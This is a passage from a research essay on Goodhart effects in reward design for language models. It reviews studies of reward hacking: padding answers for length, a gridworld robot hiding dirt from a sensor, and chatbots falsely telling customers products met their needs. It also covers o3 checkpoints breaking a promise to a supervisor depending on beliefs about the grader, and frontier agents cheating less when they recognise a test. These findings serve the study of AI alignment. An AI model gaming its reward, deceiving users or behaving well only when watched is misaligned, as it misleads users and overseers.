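If grounding works this way, the curves should cross. An experiment that used one builder and stopped at 16 nats would favour the rating, while one that continued to 64 nats would strongly favour the load test. Matching the noise levels first would remove most of the rating's early advantage and reveal the effect of grounding sooner.

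The size of the noise penalty also depends on the optimiser. The table applies when each output keeps its original score, as in best-of-n selection with one test per output. In reinforcement learning, a new builder can test the same instructions each time the policy produces them. Random errors then cancel out over many attempts, so they slow learning without changing which instructions have the highest expected reward. Grounding should therefore look worse under best-of-n than under long reinforcement learning.

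Noise alone could cause a fall if the outcome has a heavy tail, as profits can. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Capping its reward would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Ratings from 1 to 5 and pass-or-fail load tests are already bounded, so they cannot have heavy tails.

The experimenter should also test whether the load test stays accurate everywhere, because extremely detailed instructions might produce a shelf that holds any weight but takes two days to build. This means running the crossed design within the load-test arm too, with the engineer inspecting shelves from the most heavily optimised policies. If adding those inspections to the reward model's training data delays or removes a fall, the load test also fails out of range.

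## Separating causal effects from gaming of the measure

More measurements and wider training data help against noise and out-of-range failures, but a policy may still raise its score without improving true utility. The effect is causal if the bookshelf model pads its instructions because longer ones happened to earn better ratings, and adversarial if it has learned to predict the rater's judgments and tailors its instructions to them. Both effects produce padded instructions and weak shelves, so the experimenter may not be able to tell them apart from the outputs alone. To test for a causal effect, the experimenter has to intervene on the feature that the reward tracks, and to test for an adversarial one, vary the policy's capability and what it can influence.

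### Selecting long answers and lengthening them

Suppose more informative instructions lead to sturdier shelves. They are also longer, because information takes up space, but extra length by itself does nothing for the shelf. A causal graph shows this with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

length ← informativeness → sturdiness

Suppose informativeness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and sturdiness equals informativeness. Each set of instructions has 300 words, plus 50 for each unit of informativeness, plus random variation in wordiness with a standard deviation of 50 words. A rater who simply prefers longer instructions does fairly well, because length has a correlation of 0.71 with sturdiness.

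| Change | Extra words | Extra sturdiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose instructions that are naturally 100 words longer than average | 100 | 1.0 |
| Add 100 words of padding | 100 | 0 |
| Add one unit of information | 50 | 1.0 |

Choosing naturally long instructions works because, on average, half of their extra words carry information. Padding adds the same number of words without adding information, so length no longer indicates how much information an instruction contains.

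Best-of-n and Wahi's flexible optimiser keep the link because they only change how often each of the starting policy's outputs appears. Real training changes a network's weights, and may easily make the network write more in general. A causal effect should therefore be more likely under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n.

The experimenter can check whether training has changed the relation between length and sturdiness by comparing instructions of equal length, written for the same prompt, before and after training. If training has only selected among instructions, 400-word instructions will be as sturdy as they were at the start. The same is true of an extremal effect, where the policy moves further along an unchanged curve. If 400-word instructions have become worse, the curve has shifted. A general loss of ability could also shift it, so this check needs support from a direct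 intervention.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to show how a reward model can learn to reward length even when people's preferences depend only on content. In the simulation, a hidden variable raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content, so it uses length as additional evidence of content quality and gives it a weight of about 0.53. This improves its predictions for ordinary answers, but it also means that adding words without changing the content raises the reward. The paper's corrected reward model gives length a weight of about 0, but the correction works only if somebody has already identified length as the feature to remove.

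### Changing one feature alone

The intervention has to lengthen the instructions without changing anything else. The experimenter then measures its effect on the reward and on true utility, which here is sturdiness. If padding raises the reward but not sturdiness, training could produce a causal Goodhart effect. If it raises both, the raters' preference for length was at least partly right.

It is hard to change only one feature of a text, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling or improve its tone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length, they would have a model shorten a long answer and then lengthen the result. They would then compare the rewards of the shortened and re-lengthened versions. Corrections that the model always makes appear in both versions, so they cancel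 out.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews by adding typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, and its second, which began with a vowel again, both scored −5.6. The 2-point difference therefore came from the spelling, but comparing only the original with the first rewrite would have attributed it to the vowel. Across the whole set, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the simpler methods became less accurate as the errors increased.

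In real reward models, Reber and colleagues found that simply comparing long answers with short ones gave much larger effects of length than their method did. An experimenter who relied on the simple comparison could conclude that the rating arm can be gamed by padding when it is mostly rewarding the information in long answers. Their method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the feature under study. It also measures only what the reward model responds to, which a policy might never learn to exploit.

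Several methods use the same idea to build better reward models, and these models would suit the improved-rating arm. *CoLD* (2025) estimates how much length changes a score for mathematical reasoning when correctness is held fixed, then subtracts that amount. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that cause a preference from those that only accompany it. Its rewards depended less on length than those of strong alternatives.

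### Feedback after the intervention

Outcome labels alone don't prevent a causal effect. Suppose the experimenter load-tests thousands of shelves built from the starting policy's instructions and fits a reward model whose only input is the instructions' length. The model will learn that 100 extra words predict one more unit of sturdiness. This is correct for those instructions but not for padded ones, and more tests of the same kind would only confirm it. To expose the mistake, the experimenter has to test shelves built from padded instructions.

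The experiment therefore needs to cross the source of the labels with the outputs they describe:

- Ratings of the starting policy's instructions
- Ratings of the current policy's instructions, collected throughout training
- Load tests of the starting policy's instructions
- Load tests of the current policy's instructions, collected throughout training

All four arms should receive new labels at the same rate, so that the arms with feedback don't also get more data. If fresh load tests beat old-policy load tests, feedback after the intervention helps. If fresh ratings do as well as fresh load tests, raters can spot padding once they see it, and the benefit comes from feedback rather than grounding. Grounding accounts only for any lead that fresh load tests have over fresh ratings.

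Theory gives a reason to expect feedback to help. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that tries out its own policies is intervening on its environment, so standard methods can evaluate policies from the resulting data without extra assumptions about hidden causes. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses random actions for a similar purpose. A hidden cause cannot influence an action chosen at random, so anything that changes with the action must be an effect of it. In the bookshelf task, the experimenter could pad a random half of the instructions and compare the resulting shelves.

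The training data also need to identify which outcomes followed an intervention. If half the data come from ordinary instructions and half from instructions with 100 words of padding, a reward model given only total length still predicts that 100 extra words add 0.67 units of sturdiness, so the padded examples have reduced the error by only a third. If the model were also given the number of padding words, it could learn that padding adds no sturdiness.

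### The dog and the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020), a small study, shows what can happen when a learner mixes the two kinds of data. It tests standard algorithms on a problem about a dog that wants a walk. High air pressure brings sunshine 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog cannot sense the pressure, but it can see a barometer that reads correctly 90% of the time. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to high without affecting the weather.

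A walk without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain. A walk with a coat earns 4 in rain and loses 8 in sunshine. Each period spent waiting or pressing the button subtracts 1 point. With these points, a walk without a coat earns 5.1 on average after a genuine high reading and 0 after a button press. In the first version of the task, pressure varied independently from one period to the next, so the best strategy was to wait for a genuine high reading.

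Ashton trained two algorithms ten times each. The advantage actor-critic algorithm (A2C), which learns only from its current policy's experience, found the best strategy every time and averaged 4.15 points. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from a stored memory of past experience, pressed the button in all ten runs and averaged 2.05. When DQN could observe the pressure directly, it found the best strategy in all ten runs, so the task was not simply too hard for it. In a second version, where pressure tended to persist, A2C again succeeded and DQN again pressed the button in every run.

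Ashton suspects that DQN failed because its memory recorded the barometer reading without the button press that came before it. DQN would then have been unable to distinguish genuine readings, which were followed by good walks, from readings it had caused by pressing the button, which were followed by poor ones. He didn't test this explanation, which he could have done by giving the algorithm its previous action as an input.

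The study used small networks with default settings, so it is mainly of historical interest. But DQN received the true outcome of each walk as its reward for 100,000 episodes, and this did not prevent the causal effect.

Newer studies have found related errors. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained DQN agents to play Pong with a restricted view of the screen. The agents learned worse when given recordings of an expert who could see more, apparently because they couldn't see the reasons for the expert's moves. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes an agent that always picks up a key before it reaches a certain square. The agent may learn that the square predicts success and fail if it arrives without the key. Neither study compares kinds of reward, so it remains unknown whether outcome feedback reduces causal effects in language models. GRPO, like A2C, learns from the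 current policy's outputs, but a reward model fitted to old comparisons could have the same problem as DQN.

### Varying access to the measurement

To test for adversarial effects, the experimenter tries every combination of three factors: the type of reward, whether the policy can influence the measurement, and how capable the policy is. Each reward therefore needs an open version, where the policy can influence the measurement, and a closed version, where it can't. In the open load test, builders test their own shelves as the model instructs, while in the closed one a technician tests every shelf on a standard stand. In the open rating, the rater reads everything the model wrote, while in the closed one someone first removes everything except the building steps.

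The table gives invented percentages of sound shelves after heavy optimisation. Both models start at 50%.

| Reward | Access to the measurement | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improved rating | Closed | 54 | 57 |
| Improved rating | Open | 53 | 48 |
| Load test | Closed | 64 | 70 |
| Load test | Open | 63 | 46 |

With the weaker model, each arm loses 1 point when the measurement is opened, and the load test leads the rating by 10 points whether the measurement is open or closed. With the stronger model, opening the measurement makes the rating lose 9 points and the load test 24, so the load test goes from 13 points ahead to 2 points behind. The load test fails only when the policy can influence the reading, so the Goodhart effect has moved to the sensor. If the load test had also failed with the measurement closed, the experimenter would have to look for another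 cause, such as a missing part of true utility.

An experiment with only the weaker model would not have shown this. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects, so their curves are of little use here. A stronger real model would probably also start with sounder shelves, so the experimenter should report each model's change from its own starting point.

The experimenter also needs to know how often the policy interfered with the measurement. One way is to repeat a random sample of measurements independently and count the disagreements. Another is to plant the same loophole in every arm and detect when the policy uses it, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does for coding agents. That benchmark also varies how much the prompt reveals about the forbidden loophole, to test whether a warning can prevent exploits it doesn't mention.

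### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested an outcome reward with an open sensor. A robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of squares that a sensor reads as clean, including covered squares. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin.

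| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand to hide dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Written by hand to be honest | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | 23 | 0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty and demonstrations | 23 | 2 |

The first two rows are averages over 20 random layouts. The other two each describe the final behaviour of a single agent on one fixed layout. A robot that did nothing would score 20 on the proxy, so the possible gain is only 4 points. Even allowing for that small range, the sensor gives nearly the same score to the honest policy and the one that hides everything. The sensor measures the floor after the robot has acted, yet the agent trained on its readings delivered nothing.

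The last agent lost 2 points each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying a load. It stopped using the rug and delivered two loads, but it ended the episode carrying a third, which the sensor had already counted as cleaned. Osei proves that in this world the proxy gain always equals the true reward plus the number of penalised acts. With the penalty subtracted, the agent's total training reward was therefore the true reward minus the number of penalised acts, apart from a term that guides exploration. The designer had in effect supplied the true objective by listing every possible exploit in advance.

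The penalty may not explain all of the gain in true reward. The agent trained with the penalty also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations by an honest policy. When an earlier version accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, true reward fell back towards the level of the agent trained on the proxy alone. Training another agent with the demonstrations but no penalty would show how much each contributed.

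Removing the rug would directly test the effect of access to the sensor. The robot could then fool the sensor about only one load at a time, so the proxy gain and true reward could never differ by more than 1. If the trained agent then delivered the dirt, its earlier failure would have come from access to the sensor. An agent trained on the true reward would also provide a ceiling for comparison, because an agent might fail to find the bin under any reward.

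### Testing whether a policy tracks the grader

A policy that games the measure should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader (the process that scores its outputs) change, whereas a policy that pads out of habit will keep padding. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research turned this into a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They point out that such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

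The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how strongly the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents need to give users the opposite preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

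Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run. Which side it took in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. Two of the researchers had earlier found that explicit reasoning about graders also increased during this run.

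Another test made a model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

Between the checkpoints, the gap in promise-breaking rates between the two beliefs about the grader grew from 16 points to 78, so the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. An observer who saw only the runs in which the model believed that the grader rewards honesty would have missed this, and would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9%. A falling rate of visible cheating could therefore mean either that a model has stopped gaming the measure or that it has learned which kinds of cheating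 graders punish.

Reading the model's reasoning only partly helps to detect gaming. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the synthetic documents may have changed the models in other ways. But the method also detected a difference between original models and versions that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

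Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main driver of reward-seeking, which would count against the claim that outcome rewards resist gaming. But they had no arm trained on ratings, which might have had the same effect. An experimenter could run their test on the final policy from each bookshelf arm. For the load-test arm, one set of documents could state that the test takes place against a wall while buyers want free-standing shelves, and the other set could reverse this. If the policy's instructions suit the test rather than the buyers, it has learned to optimize for the measurement.

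### The latest cheating rates

Visible cheating is now rare in some of the newest models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The table also includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

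| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie here, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on a different benchmark. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the environment measures agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did exploit a flaw in a real coding benchmark. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, but they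 fit the possibility that the newer model avoids cheating when it recognises a test.

Harder or less familiar tasks can also raise the rate of gaming. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% did. If the agents in an experiment share a record of their work, one early exploit could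 spread through a whole arm and look like an effect of that arm's reward. Each arm therefore needs several separate teams, with each team counted as one run.

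## Rewarding consequences instead of opinions

Someone who rates bookshelf instructions before building the shelf is predicting how the shelf will turn out, and the instructions can make that prediction too optimistic. Liang and colleagues tested whether showing raters the consequences first removes this problem. Their study is one of the few that directly compare rewarding opinions with rewarding consequences, although the consequences were simulated. Forecasting research uses real outcomes, but it rarely includes a comparison group rewarded on opinions.

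### Advice for simulated customers

The study trained chatbots to give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. For each conversation, the researchers made up three options, each with a price and eight features, and marked each feature as positive, negative or unspecified. The chatbot could see all of this information. The customer could see the prices in some versions, but never saw the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

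Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price. The researchers defined true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that met the requirement, divided by the price paid

Suppose two televisions have 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the first gives a utility of 1 and buying the second gives 0.77. Buying a television without 8K gives −1, however cheap it is.

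The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the consequences and supplied the feedback. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and kept 1,000 of them for validation. In each comparison, the simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two businesses and chose the one that gave better service. What the customer knew when choosing depended on the type of feedback:

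- Immediate feedback: only the conversations
- Partial hindsight: also whether the purchase met the requirement
- Full hindsight: also how the other options would have turned out

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. With partial hindsight, both rose. Satisfaction and utility also moved together with full hindsight. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used a reward model fitted to the comparisons, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained on the comparisons directly.

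| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

If no customer bought anything, the chatbot's true utility would be 0. A true utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, yet their average satisfaction was equivalent to 4.9 out of 5. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern on the restaurant and course tasks, where immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility.

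### The study with people

The researchers also recruited 200 people online to try the shopping task with two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained on partial hindsight. Participants asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often participants regretted their decision.

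| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, even though one was much more useful. People's first ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on partial hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. This is what Goodhart's law predicts, although they did not report the same correlation for the untrained model, so it may have been weak before training.

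The purchases were imaginary. The chatbots' replies were also written in advance, so people in the same scenario responded to much the same text. This makes the evidence closer to ten independent observations than to 200, but the advantage of partial hindsight was consistent across the scenarios.

Another small check supports using a simulated customer. The model's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

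### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated consequences can help even if they are inaccurate. An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes about the product, and the chatbot can change that belief by exaggerating. If the simulator doesn't receive the conversation as input, its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has nothing to gain by lying about the product.

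To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own model, which predicted consequences less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

The argument works better for false claims than for bad recommendations. The simulator's prediction has to depend on which product the customer bought, and the chatbot influences that choice. If the simulator wrongly treats every television from one brand as having 8K resolution, the chatbot can earn more reward by recommending that brand. The test with the smaller simulator doesn't rule this out, because predicting whether a purchase meets a single requirement is easy and leaves little room for consistent errors.

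In other tasks, the simulator has to read the policy's output to predict the result. If a chatbot writes instructions for building a bookshelf, the bookshelf's strength depends on what the chatbot wrote, whereas a television's resolution is the same whatever it writes. The policy could therefore learn to write instructions that the simulator overrates, as it could with any reward model.

A simulation also misses any harm that comes after it ends. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much utility this can leave out, assuming that each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. After N steps, the share of the total weight still to come is

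γ^(N+1).

If each day counts 1% less than the previous day, a 30-day simulation leaves out 73% of the total weight, and a one-year simulation leaves out 2.5%. The proof assumes that the rater sees what really happens during those N steps, but a simulator would probably become less accurate as it predicted further ahead. A longer simulation would therefore catch more late harms but also introduce more errors.

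In one case from the study, partial hindsight missed part of true utility. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop sold two such models, for $950 and $770. The chatbot said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. Partial hindsight revealed nothing wrong because the purchase met the requirement, but true utility was only 0.81 because the customer had overpaid by $180. The researchers warn that partial hindsight might encourage a chatbot to conceal prices in this way. If this happened often, the Goodhart effect would take the form of unnecessary spending instead of unsuitable products.

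### The missing controls

Immediate feedback and hindsight correspond to the first two arms of the four-arm design, the immediate rating and the measured outcome. The study used the same evaluator, tasks and number of comparisons for both, which removes several common confounds. However, it had no matched-accuracy control, and the hindsight labels probably agreed better with true utility before any training, because customers who know how a purchase turned out can give more accurate feedback.

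A control could let the customer read the product table before choosing between the two chatbots, but not learn how any purchase turned out. The experimenter could hide part of the table to match the accuracy of partial hindsight. If the control worked as well as hindsight, the benefit would come from better-informed raters, and a business could get it without simulating outcomes.

The study also had no arm that trained directly on true utility. Such an arm would show whether 0.18 is low because partial hindsight is a flawed reward or because a model with 7 billion parameters can't do much better. The researchers compared the arms by training progress rather than at equal KL divergence. True utility was still improving with partial hindsight, so the results can't show whether hindsight removed the Goodhart effect or only delayed it.

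### Forecasting and the Brier score

In forecasting, the reward can come from real events, which the model usually can't influence, though it might if people act on its forecasts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the problems that forecasting systems could cause.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

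| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithmic score used in *Future-as-Label* is also proper.

### Training on real events

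*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the negative Brier score to train a model with 14 billion parameters. The first questions came from Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and the researchers later added 100,000 computer-generated ones. For each question, the model read news headlines from before the forecast date. The table compares this experiment with *Future-as-Label*, which trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions.

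| Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket (1,265) | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202, OpenAI's o1 |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated (500) | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226, Qwen3-235B |
| *Future-as-Label*, from the forecasting site Metaculus (293) | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211, Qwen3-235B |

The score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question, so it isn't directly comparable to o1's score. A single-forecast version trained with a different algorithm scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, better than any of the models.

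Before training, the model in *Future-as-Label* did little better than if it had answered 50% every time. Some of its improvement probably came from learning how much uncertainty to express. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on the Metaculus questions.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of improvement from better research. They trained an agent to search for news and make forecasts on several dates before each event. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. When one model read the articles each agent had found, the trained agent's articles improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately.

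The experiments above used past events, but *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on live events for eight days. Each evening, the system issued 500 questions about the next day, and an agent searched the web and recorded its forecasts. The following evening, the system looked up the results, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the model. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day.

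On average, 35.65% of the results were not available in time, and the system dropped those questions. This could bias the reward if the missing results differ from the rest. Suppose 80 of 100 planned events go ahead, and the system drops 10 of the 20 that don't because cancellations take longer to confirm. The model then trains on 80 successes out of 90, so the forecast that gets the most reward is 89%, although the true rate is 80%. The model learns to overestimate how often events go ahead, even though every result it trains on is correct.

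The agents could also look up betting odds. Copying the odds is a good way to earn an outcome reward, but an agent that does this may be learning to find other people's opinions. Han and colleagues note that nobody has systematically studied how this affects what forecasting agents learn.

### Drift towards certainty

Lee and colleagues warn that an outcome reward can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100% when a model trains on the same events repeatedly. The model can get a perfect score on those events by memorising each result and reporting it with complete certainty. If it then forecasts 100% for new events that have a 70% chance of happening, its expected Brier score is 0.30, instead of the 0.21 it would get by forecasting 70%. The training reward improves while true utility gets worse, even though the reward comes from real events. To avoid this, the Polymarket experiment trained the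 model on each question only once.

The training algorithm can cause the same drift. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each forecast, and the standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the Polymarket experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but that model sometimes switched languages or produced gibberish. Some events are almost certain, but the model trained with standard GRPO also gave a probability of exactly 0 to events that were merely unlikely.

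Ye and colleagues explain how the division can remove a proper scoring rule's incentive for honesty. Suppose rain has an 80% chance, and half of the model's forecasts are 75% and half are 85%. If it rains, the Brier scores are 0.0625 and 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If it stays dry, they are 0.5625 and 0.7225, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lesson from a dry day four times as much as the lesson from a rainy one. For a large group of forecasts, the model learns as if the chance of rain were

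(0.8/0.02) / (0.8/0.02 + 0.2/0.08) = 94%.

The target also moves with the forecasts. If they centre on 94% with the same spread, the target becomes about 98%. The true chance is still 80%, but the updates keep pushing the model towards certainty.

Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the honest forecast as the target, and *Future-as-Label* also used this method in training. With more than two possible outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation can flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes instead of making forecasts more extreme. The analysis covers only how a model reports probabilities from fixed evidence, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent that also searches for evidence will be well calibrated.

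Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training a model with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the logarithmic score. With either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse during training, mainly because the forecasts became too confident. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's top choice was right, hardly changed, so an experimenter who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

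GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards could also distort a comparison between outcome rewards and judges' scores. With outcome rewards, the division can weight one result more heavily than another. It can't do this when a judge scores forecasts before the event, because the judge doesn't know the result. Standard GRPO might therefore make outcome rewards look worse than they are, so an experimenter should leave out the division in every arm.

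### Rubric rewards for forecasts

Outcome rewards are slow and noisy, so *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding good research instead. A language model checks the agent's searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes against 15 criteria, without access to the event's result. A serious violation, such as inventing a fact, reduces the reward to −1.

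To support this approach, the researchers examined 150 forecasts from leading agents and found that forecasts with research errors were right about as often as forecasts without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the same finding suggests that avoiding those errors may do little to improve forecasts. The evidence for either conclusion is limited because the researchers used only 30 questions and counted a forecast as right if it favoured the correct side, regardless of its confidence.

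Chai and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters and tested it on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and 126 from Polymarket. They also changed the agent's harness, the software that manages its tools and memory, so that the agent can summarise its findings and clear everything else. The table gives Brier scores. The two Polymarket scores for rubric training with the standard harness are calculated from each agent's reported gap to the market.

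| Agent | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harness, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Standard harness, rubric with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Standard harness, rubric with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| New harness, trained on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| New harness, examples then rubric with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| New harness, examples then rubric with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

The best agent beat several much larger models, though the market's own prices scored 0.134 on the Polymarket questions. Much of the improvement on those questions came from the new harness and the worked examples, before the rubric training. Rubric training with PPO then improved the score from 0.162 to 0.147, but with only 126 questions, that difference could be due to chance. The gain on ForecastBench was larger. With the standard harness, PPO made the Polymarket forecasts worse than the untrained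 model's.

The rubric also lets the agent use betting odds as a starting point for its probabilities. In one case, an agent first put the chance that a character in a television programme would say "leprechaun" at 4%, then raised it to 95% after finding episode previews and a high market price. The event happened, but the agent had explicitly relied on the market. As in *FutureWorld*, an experimenter would have to block betting sites to find out how well the agent forecasts by itself.

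Chai and colleagues prove that a perfectly calibrated rubric gives the same average training update as an outcome reward, with less noise. Their proof assumes that the rubric score for each stage of research equals the change in the agent's expected final reward, which might stop being true under optimisation. They also show that a slightly inaccurate rubric can still be better than an outcome reward if its errors are small compared with the noise it removes. But that result applies to a fixed policy, and training could move the policy towards research that the rubric overrates.

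On ForecastBench, the agent trained with GRPO became more confident as it did more research, but its forecasts did not improve. Between its first and last summaries, its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score went from 0.176 to 0.183. The change in score is small, and the same agent's forecasts on Polymarket questions did improve as it worked. The ForecastBench result is worth checking in a longer experiment.

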